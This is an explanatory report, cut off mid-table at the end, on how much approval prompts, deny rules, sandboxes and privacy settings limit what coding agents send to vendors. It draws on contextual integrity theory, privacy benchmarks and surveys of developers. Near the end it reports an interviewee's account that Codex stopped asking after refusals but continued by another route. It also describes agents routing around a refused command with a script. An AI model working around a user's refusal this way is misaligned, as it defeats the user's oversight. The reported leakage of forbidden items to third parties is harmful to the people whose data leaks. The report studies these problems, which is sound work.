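# Do User Permission Controls Constrain What AI Coding Agents Collect?

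## What leaves the machine when a coding agent works

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the code editor Cursor, is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a developer's request. The program usually runs on the developer's own computer while the model runs on a company's servers, so the program has to send part of the developer's project to those servers. It may also send usage statistics and crash reports, pass data to connected services, or copy files for other purposes. Vendors offer users several controls over what is sent, including approval prompts, lists of forbidden files and privacy settings. Each control acts at some point between the developer's disk and a company's storage, and what it prevents depends on that point.

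### The loop between model and harness

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out actions, prompts the user and communicates with the vendor's servers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code's harness can access every file in the folder where the user starts it, run any command the user could type, and read the project's recent change history. It needs the user's permission to access files elsewhere.

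*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one small job in Codex. The user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. The harness sends a model request containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force and the name of the current folder, followed by the user's sentence. The model replies with a tool call, which is a single action for the harness to perform. In this case, it is the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the call and the printed text to the end of the request, and sends the whole request again, so the file's contents are now part of the model's input. The model can then reply with another tool call, such as an edit, or with a closing message that ends the turn.

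So each model request contains the earlier ones, and Bolin concedes that the traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length. If every step adds about *k* bytes, *n* requests carry *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk*, or *kn*(*n* + 1)/2, bytes in all. In a task of twenty requests, a file that the model calls for in its third reply is sent seventeen times. OpenAI's servers could store the conversation, but Codex resends it each time, partly to suit customers with "zero data retention", OpenAI's promise not to keep data after processing it. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a summary. Later requests may then omit the full text of a file, but OpenAI has already received it.

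Some of this sending is unavoidable when the model runs on a remote server, because the model cannot repair a function that is missing from its input. Encrypting the code in transit does not change this, since the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. A developer who wants no code to leave can run a model on their own hardware. Codex, for example, can send its requests to any server that implements the same interface.

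Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal* argues that coding agents owe much of their ability to the user's own files. A chatbot's builders have to choose which sources it will search, whereas a user who starts an agent in a project folder supplies the relevant material at very little cost to the vendor. If that is right, an agent that reads less will often perform worse, and vendors probably won't limit how much their agents read without some outside pressure.

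### Reading, sending, keeping, using

Data can pass through four stages. First, a program on the developer's machine reads a file. Second, the harness sends the contents to someone else's computer. Third, the recipient keeps a copy for a length of time called the retention period. Fourth, the recipient uses the copy for something beyond the task, such as training its next model.

A coding agent can read files without sending them off the machine. Cursor's staff explained in reply to Alphayellowcat, in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, that Cursor now builds a search index of the project on the developer's own disk and runs the agent's searches there. The index covers the project, but the model request needs only what a search returns. When the model calls a tool to read a particular file, though, the agent sends what it reads. In the loop that Bolin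 describes, the result of a tool call goes straight into the next request, and no step in between gives the user a second look at it.

When a consumer opts out of model training in Claude Code, the session still reaches Anthropic, but Anthropic may not train on it and keeps it for 30 days instead of five years. Data Leverage described these terms in January 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) gives the same two periods as of November. Anthropic also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive from the conversations it may train on, unless someone has copied that content in directly. Whatever the user chose, Anthropic may still use a conversation that its safety systems have flagged.

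Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to plain-text files on the developer's own disk and keeps them for 30 days by default. If the agent reads a password, those files will contain a copy that another program may find.

### Five channels

Most of the code that leaves the machine is in model requests, which may reach more than one company. Cursor first sends a request to its own servers, which assemble the final prompt and forward it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another model provider. According to the April 2026 Chinese version of Cursor's security page, *安全*, requests go through Cursor's servers even when users enter their own OpenAI key. Cursor may also send requests in the background to gather context or look for bugs the user might want to see.

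A related but separate channel is background uploads, which the harness sends without any tool call by the model. Cursor's former search index, which was on by default, is a well-documented case. When a developer opened a folder, the editor computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of each file and arranged the hashes in a tree, so that a change to any file also changed the hashes above it. Every ten minutes it compared this tree with the server's copy and uploaded the files that differed. Cursor's servers split the files into chunks, turned each chunk into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stored the embeddings with scrambled file names. For users in privacy mode, they stored no readable code. Cursor has since replaced this scheme with the local index. Background uploads can be much cruder. Gergely reports in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to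 the cloud* that xAI's Grok Build sent whole projects regardless of what the agent had read.

Telemetry consists of usage measurements and error reports sent to the vendor or its analytics suppliers. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code's telemetry covers latency, reliability and usage patterns but not code or file paths. Error reports contain messages and stack traces, which list the functions that were running when something failed. Traffic captures in Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* show that several agents send telemetry and model requests to different addresses, so a company's firewall can tell them apart.

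Connected tools add recipients that the vendor does not control. Many agents accept extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside programs offer functions to a model, such as searching the company wiki or posting to an issue tracker. Whoever runs the tool receives whatever the model writes into the call. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* classes these tools as separate services, each with its own region, and Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox does not extend to them. Anything the tool returns, such as a wiki page, also goes to the model's company in the next model request.

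Finally, users can send a transcript, the full log of a session with its prompts, file contents and command output. In Claude Code, the `/feedback` command sends Anthropic a copy of the conversation, including code. The user can send the current session or the project's sessions from the last 24 hours or seven days. Anthropic keeps these reports for five years, even if the user's ordinary sessions expire after 30 days.

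All of this applies when the agent runs on the developer's machine. Vendors also offer cloud sessions, in which the agent works on the vendor's computers. For these sessions, Anthropic copies the whole repository to a virtual machine before the model reads any of it. Cursor does the same for its Cloud Agents, and says it deletes its encrypted copies once the agent has finished.

### The controls

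Seven kinds of control bear on these flows.

- Approval prompts: the harness asks the user before it carries out a tool call.
- Deny rules and ignore files: settings that tell the harness to refuse certain tool calls, such as reads of a named file, or to skip certain files.
- Written instructions: sentences, typed in the chat or saved in a project file, that tell the model to leave something alone.
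- Sandboxes: the operating system confines the agent's commands to certain folders and network addresses.
- Account switches: settings held by the vendor that govern training, retention or a "privacy mode".
- Telemetry settings: options on the user's machine that turn off measurements or error reports.
- Server-side flags: settings on the vendor's servers that change what the installed program does without an update. The vendor sets these, and users may never see them.

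Soldani ranks some of these by strength: an instruction is advisory, while the harness enforces a permission rule and the operating system enforces a sandbox. But even a rule that the harness reliably applies to every tool call does not affect data that moves without a tool call. Assessing a control therefore also requires knowing which of the four stages it acts on and in which of the five channels.

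### One fix in a project of 200 files

Most software projects are stored in a repository, a folder of files with a record of their changes, usually kept by a program called Git. When developers finish a change, they save it as a commit, which records the state of the project's files at that moment along with a date, an author, a short message and a pointer to the previous commit. The chain of commits is the Git history, which sits in a hidden folder named `.git` inside the project. The history keeps content that later versions remove, so that people can go back to it. If a developer deletes a password from a file and commits the change, the password is still in the history, and anyone who has the history can print the old version with one command. Developers can keep a file out of the history from the start by listing it in a file named `.gitignore`, and they usually do this for files that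 hold passwords.

Suppose a billing program has 200 files. One of them, `.env`, holds the password to the live database and a key for the payment service. The developers have listed it in `.gitignore`, so it is on the disk but not in the Git history. The other 199 files are in the repository. Three years ago, someone typed another server's password into `billing.py`, noticed, and deleted it, but nobody changed the password on the server. No current file contains that password, but it is still in the Git history. A user now asks the agent to fix the function in `billing.py` that computes late fees.

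In a smooth run, the agent searches for the function's name and gets matching lines from four files. It reads two of them in full, `billing.py` and its tests, then edits the function and runs the tests. The requests to the model have repeatedly included those two files and a few lines from the other two, but nothing from the remaining 196 files and neither secret. Small changes in the run can expose the secrets. If the tests fail because they cannot reach the database, opening `.env` is an obvious next step for an agent, and every later request then includes its contents. If the agent runs `git log -p billing.py`, a sensible way to find out when the calculation changed, the output includes the deleted line with the old password.

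The task does not limit a background upload in this way. Cursor's former index would have skipped `.env` because of `.gitignore` and uploaded the other 199 files for processing. It took commit identifiers and scrambled file names from the Git history but no contents, so the old password would have stayed on the machine. A harness that bundles the repository with its history sends the old password but not `.env`, and one that copies the entire folder, including hidden files and folders, sends both.

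Telemetry would record that the agent ran a search, two reads, an edit and a test run, and how long each took. Error reports are riskier because an error message can include the data that caused the error. According to Soldani, Claude Code removes file paths and text matching known secret patterns from the reports before they leave the machine.

Suppose the user has also connected the team's issue tracker. The agent fetches the bug report and sends it to the model's company with the next request. It then posts a comment about the fix, which reaches the tracker's operator. That comment can repeat anything in the conversation so far, including the database password in the run where the tests failed.

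After the session, Claude Code may show a short satisfaction survey and then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. A user who agrees uploads the conversation and the raw session log. Anthropic first redacts known key and token patterns but leaves source code and file contents as they are. The payment key probably has a recognisable format, but a database password that a developer made up does not, so it would most likely be uploaded unredacted.

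## Contextual integrity as a test of consent

In the billing example, the database password could leave the machine in a model request, in a comment on the issue tracker or in a transcript sent after a survey. A user might accept one of these and object strongly to another. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, accounts for the difference. It holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from.

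### Five parameters

Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to deal with surveillance in public places, where existing accounts of privacy gave unsatisfying answers. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice" to argue that each social setting has its own norms about which information is appropriate to gather there and how that information may be passed on. Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that breaking either kind of norm is a violation. His example of a norm that has become law is the burden police must meet to obtain someone's detailed phone records.

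Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, later put these norms into a single form that describes a flow by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the constraint under which the information passes, such as confidentiality or legal compulsion). She argues that nobody can judge a flow without specifying all five.

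Changing one value can make a proper flow improper. *Privacy*, part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, gives the example that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor but would mind the doctor selling the records to a marketing company. In an example from Nissenbaum, the transmission principle changes. People in the street can see who is looking at them but not who is behind a video camera, although the camera's defenders point out that any passer-by could see the same people.

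According to Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2009), people who complain about privacy mostly object to improper sharing, not to sharing itself. This view suits coding agents, because the user wants some of the code to reach the model. Under contextual integrity, a proper model request does not reduce privacy. If privacy meant secrecy, every request would reduce it, and users could only decide how much to give up for a working program.

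### Flows granted and flows that occur

The five parameters allow a working definition of over-collection. Write a flow as

*f* = (subject, sender, recipient, type, principle).

Let *G* be the set of flows that a user would recognise as granted if shown all five values, and let *A* be the set of flows that actually occur. Over-collection is *A* \ *G*, the flows that occur but that the user would not recognise as granted. A flow belongs to *G* only if the user would accept every one of its values, so a file sent to the expected company on unexpected terms is not in *G*. Flows in *G* that never occur do no harm. The billing example has many of these, since the user would probably have let the agent read most of the source files, but it read only two in full.

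*G* depends on what users would recognise rather than what they clicked, because they are never asked about most of what they expect. Finding out what is in it therefore requires asking people. *A* is easier to establish, though a traffic capture reveals only part of it. The capture can often identify the recipient and the type of information, but not how long the company keeps its copy or what it does with it. Files that the agent only searches on the user's own disk are not in *A*, since Nissenbaum uses "flow" for information that passes from one party to another.

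Nissenbaum wrote her definition for personal information, but a formula for late fees is not about any person. For project files, it makes sense to treat the subject as whoever has a stake in the information, usually the business that owns the code. Here are three flows that the request to fix the late-fee function might cause.

| | Repair | Failing test | Background upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | the business whose fee rules the code records | the business, and the customers whose records the password opens | the business, and every colleague named in the Git history |
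| Sender | the harness, for a tool call the task needs | the harness, for a tool call the model chose when the tests failed | the harness, without any tool call |
| Recipient | the company that runs the model | the company that runs the model | the vendor's storage |
| Type | `billing.py` and its tests | the password to the live database | 199 files and their history, including the old server password |
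| Transmission principle | for the repair, then deletion after the agreed period | kept for as long as the rest of the session | automatic, for a purpose the vendor chose |

Nearly every user would recognise the repair flow. The failing-test flow goes to the same company in the same session, but for most people the type of information puts it outside *G*. This flow is also avoidable, because a test program can load the password from `.env` without the model seeing it. The background upload would be over-collection even if it contained only `billing.py`, which the user has already agreed to send, because the recipient and the transmission principle are different.

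The most awkward case is a variant of the repair flow in which the user's account allows training, so the company may keep the session for five years and train models on it. The bytes, the request and the destination are the same as in the repair column, and only the transmission principle has changed. Whether the flow is in *G* depends on whether this user knows about the account setting and accepts it.

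Over-collection can also occur in what an agent writes to other people. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which describes a system that makes an agent spell out the five parameters before it acts, lists three ways such a flow goes wrong. The agent may give more detail than the task needs, as when it pastes the whole `.env` file into a bug report to show one wrong setting. It may reach too wide an audience, as when it posts on a tracker that outside contractors can read. Or it may omit the sensitive fact but give enough context for the reader to deduce it. For example, if it comments that the late-fee bug affected a single large account, anyone who knows the accounts can tell which customer pays late.

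### What "allow reading this file?" leaves out

A typical approval prompt identifies an action and a file. This implies a sender and, for users who remember what the file contains, indicates the type of information. The prompt does not state the recipient, purpose or retention period. Taken literally, it covers only a program opening a file on the user's own disk. But the model needs the result, so agreeing to the read in practice means agreeing to the transfer, which with Cursor reaches two companies.

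In Claude Code, the same click can also authorise different flows, depending on a training choice the user may have made months earlier on another screen. If the prompt described the flow in full, it might read, "Send the password to your live database to Anthropic, which may keep it for five years and train on it?" Some people who would approve the short version would surely refuse this one. Claude Code doesn't ask at all before reading files inside the project folder.

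Settings that replace individual prompts tend to be vaguer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and surveyed 21 permission systems from the research literature. In the Claude chatbot, they found three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". A user who picks "Always allow" approves a kind of action without specifying the files or occasions. The research systems often specify the recipient better, but they are mostly designed to protect against outsiders or a misbehaving agent. Only one of the 21 accounts for users who might want to keep data from the company that provides the agent.

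*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives reason to doubt that a more detailed permission prompt would be enough. It argues that even clearer website privacy notices would rest on the flawed assumption that people can grasp all the relevant facts at the moment of choice. Nissenbaum wants substantive norms that limit what a company may collect and pass on, whatever the visitor has clicked. The 2019 article makes the point more generally, arguing that "notice and choice" is a procedure that any practice can satisfy as long as someone gave notice and someone agreed.

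Agents make the moment of choice harder still. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, points out that consent is usually treated as a single event, whereas one instruction to an agent sets off many actions, including retries after failures. In its example, an agent gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another, but the first restaurant already has the address. Similarly, if the billing agent opens `.env`, finds that the password does not help and tries something else, undoing its edits restores the project but does not undo the password's disclosure. The workshop concluded that asking about every step would not solve the problem, because cookie banners have already trained people to click without reading.

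### People who never see the prompt

*G* belongs to the user, but much of the data in a project doesn't. Suppose the billing tests use fifty real invoices that a developer copied from the live system. The agent reads the tests, and the harness sends a customer's name, address and overdue balance to the model's company. The developer would recognise this flow, since reading the tests is an ordinary part of the job, so by the definition above it isn't over-collection. But the customer gave those details to the business to receive a bill. For the customer, both the recipient and the transmission principle are new, and the customer never sees a permission prompt.

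Colleagues are in a similar position. The output of `git log` includes the name and usually the email address of whoever made each change, so a request that contains the old server password also identifies the person who typed it by mistake. Teammates expect to see each other's names in the history, but few were thinking of a model provider when they made their commits. Employers are better placed because they can sign a contract that fixes the recipient and retention period for company accounts, but that contract doesn't cover a developer who opens the same project with a personal account.

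*Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gives an office example of the problem, in which an insurance agent tells her assistant to send a client's insurance information to a co-worker over Slack. The paper describes the flow with five parameters: the client is the subject, the insurance agent the sender, the co-worker the recipient, insurance information the type and a direct message the transmission principle. Only the insurance agent gives an instruction, and whether the flow is proper depends partly on facts she leaves out, such as the co-worker's role in the case.

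Jenkins and colleagues leave open whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who have never dealt with the agent. They suggest that agents acting for several people will need some form of group consent, and they note that withdrawing consent midway may not reach recipients who have already stored the data. Contextual integrity offers an alternative because it doesn't rest on individual consent. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) records that participants at the June 2026 symposium on the theory, where Nissenbaum was on the opening panel, named this as its main advantage for agents. A coding agent's handling of the customer's invoice can violate contextual integrity even though the developer agreed to everything, so the agent can pass the test of *A* \ *G* and still fail Nissenbaum's.

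### How often agents respect such norms

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) measures whether agents follow such norms when nobody is attacking them. Its benchmark, AgentCIBench, tests computer-use agents, which operate applications such as email and calendars for a user. Each scenario specifies the contents of the user's apps, an everyday request, a recipient, the items the output must include and the items it must leave out. An agent leaks if its output contains any forbidden item.

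The researchers wrote 28 requests by hand. An automated search varied them, tried the variants on stand-in models and kept those in which a stand-in both finished the task and disclosed something it shouldn't have. Each of the resulting 117 scenarios tests how the agent handles one parameter. In 18, a forbidden item, such as a neighbouring calendar entry, sits next to the one the task needs, so the agent has to select the right type of information. In 75, the request is vague ("summarise my list"), so the agent has to work out the transmission principle. In the other 24, the content would suit another recipient but not the one the user named.

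Goel and Gurevych tested fifteen models on all the scenarios. Twelve leaked in more than half of them, and the average leakage rate was 67.9%. Because a model can lower its leakage rate by refusing tasks, they also calculated the rate among attempted tasks by dividing the leakage rate by the share of tasks the model did not refuse. For GPT-5.4, that is 18.8% / (1 − 0.419), or about 32%.

| Model | Included everything required | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it tried |
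|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed tasks best but also leaked the most, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 completed most tasks and rarely leaked, so a model's ability to complete tasks is a poor guide to how well it protects information. Even Opus leaked more often when it had to use the apps through their actual interface. It leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced an output, and Sonnet in 8 of 10, though these samples are small because many runs hit the step limit first. In one of these runs, a user asked Opus to tell Nora which to-do items were left, and it sent her all twelve, including those about the vet, the plumber and an outside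 business contact.

Much of this seems to happen because agents don't consider the recipient unless told to. Instructing three of the models to write down the recipient and the applicable norms before answering reduced average leakage on attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2% and raised the share of outputs with everything required from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate filter model that redacted drafts without knowing the task also reduced leakage, but it removed so much that only 22.5% of the outputs were still complete, consistent with the theory's prediction that sensitivity judged in isolation is a bad guide to what to share.

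Goel and Gurevych caution that their lists of forbidden items encode judgements that may vary between cultures, organisations and users. Two human annotators agreed closely with the automatic scoring on whether an output contains a listed item, but this doesn't show that the item belongs on the list. The pool is also deliberately hard, so the rates can be used to rank models but not to estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use.

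AgentCIBench does not cover coding agents, and its design further limits what it can show about them. In every scenario, the agent receives the contents of the user's apps, including forbidden items, before it decides what to write. If a remote company runs the model, that company has the data even if the agent discloses none of the forbidden items. AgentCIBench therefore tests what an agent passes on to third parties, which corresponds to the comment on the issue tracker, but does not measure over-collection by the model's provider.

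### Unsettled norms, custom and disagreement

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* reports that a review of scientists who discuss the theory found "no dissenters", but some of the more useful doubts come from people who work with it. Jenkins and colleagues record a dispute over whether to revise the theory, supplement it or drop it. Those who would drop it argue that agents do not yet operate under well-defined norms, so there is nothing to compare an information flow with. Nissenbaum and dozens of co-authors are more hopeful in *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, a 2026 paper from Google. According to the abstract on co-author Lillian Tsai's Google Research page, agents should comply with societal norms and expectations, and engineers should build an understanding of those norms into them. The paper lists how to do this as a set of open research problems, which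 gives the sceptics considerable support.

For coding agents the objection is probably half right. Developers do have settled norms about passwords, which is why they keep `.env` out of the Git history, and client contracts had confidentiality clauses long before coding agents existed. But there is no settled norm for how long a model provider may keep a function it helped to repair, or whether the provider may train on that function. Telemetry is an even harder case. Nissenbaum concedes in the 2019 article that her norms don't cover raw signals such as mouse clicks, because they have no evident meaning, and a log of how long each tool call took is fairly similar.

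Another worry is that a theory built on norms will favour whatever people are used to. Nissenbaum replies that norms must be legitimate, and that they can be judged by the purposes and values of their setting, such as relieving pain and curing disease in healthcare. A new practice may therefore be better than the custom it replaces. This reply works less well when a company can shape the custom. At the 2026 symposium, Noah Apthorpe used the term "context gaming" for an organisation's use of design tricks to make a doubtful information flow look expected. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe a study of high-school students who seemed to accept classroom software but may only have been complying, since they had no choice about using it.

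This is a serious problem for the definition of over-collection. If vendors uploaded whole projects by default for long enough, users would come to expect it, *G* would grow, and *A* \ *G* would shrink without any change in the traffic. Apthorpe suggests applying a test of necessity alongside the test of norms, much like the European rule that limits personal data to what a purpose requires. The late-fee repair needed two files and a few lines from two others, regardless of what users expect. The test of norms is still useful because a company can define its purpose broadly enough to need almost anything, and users' expectations are a check on that.

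Finally, people disagree about what an agent should share. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate a traveller who uses a specialist booking service, and it would be too loose for someone who wants nobody to have their passport details. If *G* differs from user to user, the same traffic can be over-collection for one developer and not for another. This follows from the definition and isn't a fault in it, but *G* would be useless to a vendor if the differences were large and random.

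In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide what a personal assistant could share in a range of situations. The decisions depended on the context, but each person was consistent within a context and often agreed with other participants. A model trained to predict the decisions was right 85.1% of the time, and 66.9% without the person's earlier choices. Participants also often granted more or less access than was appropriate, which is another reason not to infer *G* from their clicks. The study concerned people's own data in areas such as health, finance and entertainment, so it does not show how far developers would agree about code that belongs to an employer.

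## Approval prompts and the people who answer them

Developers give most of their explicit consent by answering approval prompts. How much these prompts limit what a coding agent collects depends on which tool calls trigger them and how developers respond.

### From tool call to remembered answer

In the billing example, the agent edits the late-fee function and then has to run the tests. The model replies with a tool call for `pytest`, the usual command for running Python tests. Claude Code's harness goes through several checks before running the command.

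Under the permission rules in Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule makes the harness ask the user for approval, and an allow rule lets the call run without asking. The harness checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. If the model puts several commands on one line, the harness splits the line and must have a reason to allow each part.

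If no rule matches, the harness allows a file read inside the project, but its handling of a command like `pytest` depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, the harness asks the user. In auto mode, it passes the call to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block it. The harness then asks the user only if the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in the session.

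The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation is for `npm test`. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands that begin with `npm test`, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. If the user approves, the harness runs the command. If the user refuses, the agent stops, unless the user typed a comment with the refusal, in which case the model receives the comment as the reason and continues.

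"Don't ask again" lasts longest. When a user chooses it for a command, the harness saves an allow rule in a settings file inside the repository, and the rule applies to every later session there. (Approval for file edits ends with the session.) The user approves only the wording of the command, and what it does can change. A test command runs whatever is in the test files, which change frequently, often because the agent has edited them. If the agent later adds a line that prints the database settings to find out why a connection fails, the saved rule lets the tests run without another prompt, and the password goes to Anthropic with the rest of the output.

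Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system by default keeps the agent's commands off the network and stops them from changing files outside the project folder. Codex takes actions within those limits without asking and asks for approval only when an action has to go beyond them. Users can also have a reviewer agent approve or deny these requests for them.

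### What runs without a question

The following summary of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's page leaves out a few specially protected files and any rules the user has written.

| Setting | Read a project file | Edit a project file | Run a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | runs | asks | asks, except for a built-in list of read-only commands |
| Claude Code, auto | runs | runs | classifier decides |
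| Claude Code, bypass permissions | runs | runs | runs |
| Codex, usual default | runs | runs | runs inside the sandbox, asks to go beyond it |
| Codex, "untrusted" policy | runs | runs | asks, except for known-safe reads |
| Codex, read-only | runs | asks | asks |

Under all of these settings, the agent can read project files without asking. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists file reads and text searches as needing no approval. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and for users who want to review every action, but even in Manual mode users aren't asked to approve ordinary reads inside the project. The built-in list of read-only commands includes `cat`, `head`, `grep` and read-only forms of `git`, so it should cover `git log -p billing.py`, which prints the old server password in the billing example.

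In auto mode, the harness prompts the user the first time the agent uses its file tools to read a path outside the project folder. If the user agrees to keep allowing such reads, the harness records the answer and doesn't ask again. A developer who lets the agent look at a neighbouring project may therefore also have given it access to tax returns in another folder. The user can instead refuse all such reads from then on, or refuse only this one and be prompted again next time.

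*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures from OpenAI on how rarely approval prompts come up. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and would not have triggered a prompt. The other 720 would have interrupted the user.

Many users then turn off the approval prompts that remain. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks for a session or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with `python` allows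 nearly anything, because a Python program can open any file the user can. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff doing the same, and one staff member's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with all safeguards off.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already picked another default. As of September, new sessions for Enterprise customers and customers who pay through the API still started in Manual mode.

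### What developers say they do

Researchers first studied this problem on phones. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied whether people noticed and understood the permissions that apps requested. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), a field study by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues, applied contextual integrity to the same system. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues summarize this work as showing that users have limited attention for permissions, limited understanding of them and preferences that depend on context. They add that phone apps request access to known resources, such as the camera, whereas an agent composes its requests as the task unfolds, so a developer has to judge both what a command would do and whether it fits the job.

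To learn how developers make that judgement, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026. Nine worked in Sweden, and twelve used Claude Code. The researchers then based a survey on the interview findings, and 115 practitioners completed it.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agent does, and 24.3% claimed partial understanding. But almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described partial or no understanding. They mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files, logs and output, and were less clear about how the agent decides when to ask and how companies use the data. Salerno and colleagues caution that people usually overestimate their understanding. The survey gives some reason to agree, because 62.6% of respondents also doubted that agents do what they claim to be doing,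 so at least a third must have reported both full understanding and doubt.

Eight respondents had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so 107 answered the questions about prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) reported becoming less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. One interviewee said they worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after enough similar requests. Another said that stopping every ten seconds to click defeated the purpose of using an agent.

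Repeated requests wear down users' attention, which the industry calls approval fatigue. This is a problem for systems such as Wu and colleagues', which predict a user's decisions partly from earlier ones, because a system trained on fatigued users' decisions will learn to approve. Salerno and colleagues argue that vendors should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

People still pay more attention to some requests than others, though. Most (76.6%) look harder at requests to write, delete or gain administrator rights, and 63.6% look harder at unexpected requests. Interviewees were more careful at work than on personal projects, and less careful under a deadline.

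All of this is self-reported by people the researchers recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media. The sample probably overrepresents developers with strong views on permissions. The survey cannot show whether people who say they read prompts carefully still do so after dozens of prompts in one afternoon.

### The permission that people grant most readily

Of the 107 people surveyed, 105 (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But 66 (61.7%) would always refuse an agent access to sensitive data, so at least 64 people gave both answers. Similarly, 58.9% would always refuse access to email and other personal information.

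With a remote model, letting an agent read a file is nearly the same as sending the file's contents. A developer who objects to sending the password in `.env` but is lenient about file reads is therefore lenient about the operation that sends it. The two answers would be compatible if reading a file and sharing its contents were separate acts.

People probably rank reads as safe because they are thinking about damage to the project, and a read changes nothing on the disk. In the survey, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and one interviewee who was wary of deletion relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts should state whether the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings when they cannot. By that standard, reading `.env` would deserve one of the strongest warnings, because Git can restore a deleted file but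 cannot undo the disclosure of a password, which the user would have to change.

Some interviewees did think about where their data goes. One considered who receives the code and whether a company might train on it, and another was more comfortable with models that run on the employer's own servers. In contextual integrity terms, they were judging the recipient and the transmission principle, which approval prompts leave out. A third decided before starting work whether a project was safe to share and, after that, worried less about what happened out of sight. This habit is sensible, but one decision for the whole project also covers `.env`, which sits in the same folder as code the developer is happy to send.

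The agent doesn't ask before it opens a project file, so even people who would "never" share sensitive data can't refuse at that point. Only 26.2% of respondents watch which files the agent reads, and nearly half (45.8%) wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system that showed everywhere the agent had been.

Even an explicit refusal may not block everything the user intends it to. One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask first, and turned down several requests. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new route respected the earlier refusals. Agents normally look for another route when one is blocked. In the billing example, if a user refuses a command that prints the database settings, the agent may run a short script that loads them instead. Salerno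 and colleagues want prompts to distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading the passwords file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password.

### A simulated day of overreach

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, observed people's permission decisions instead of asking about them, though in a simulation and with a general assistant rather than a coding agent. The analysis covers 113 US residents from outside the software industry, who each supervised a scripted assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 served the day's stated goals and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and reading private messages.

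One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model had already approved eight harmless actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven overreach actions. A third group set rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| Share blocked | Approval of every action | Automated review first | Rules set in advance |
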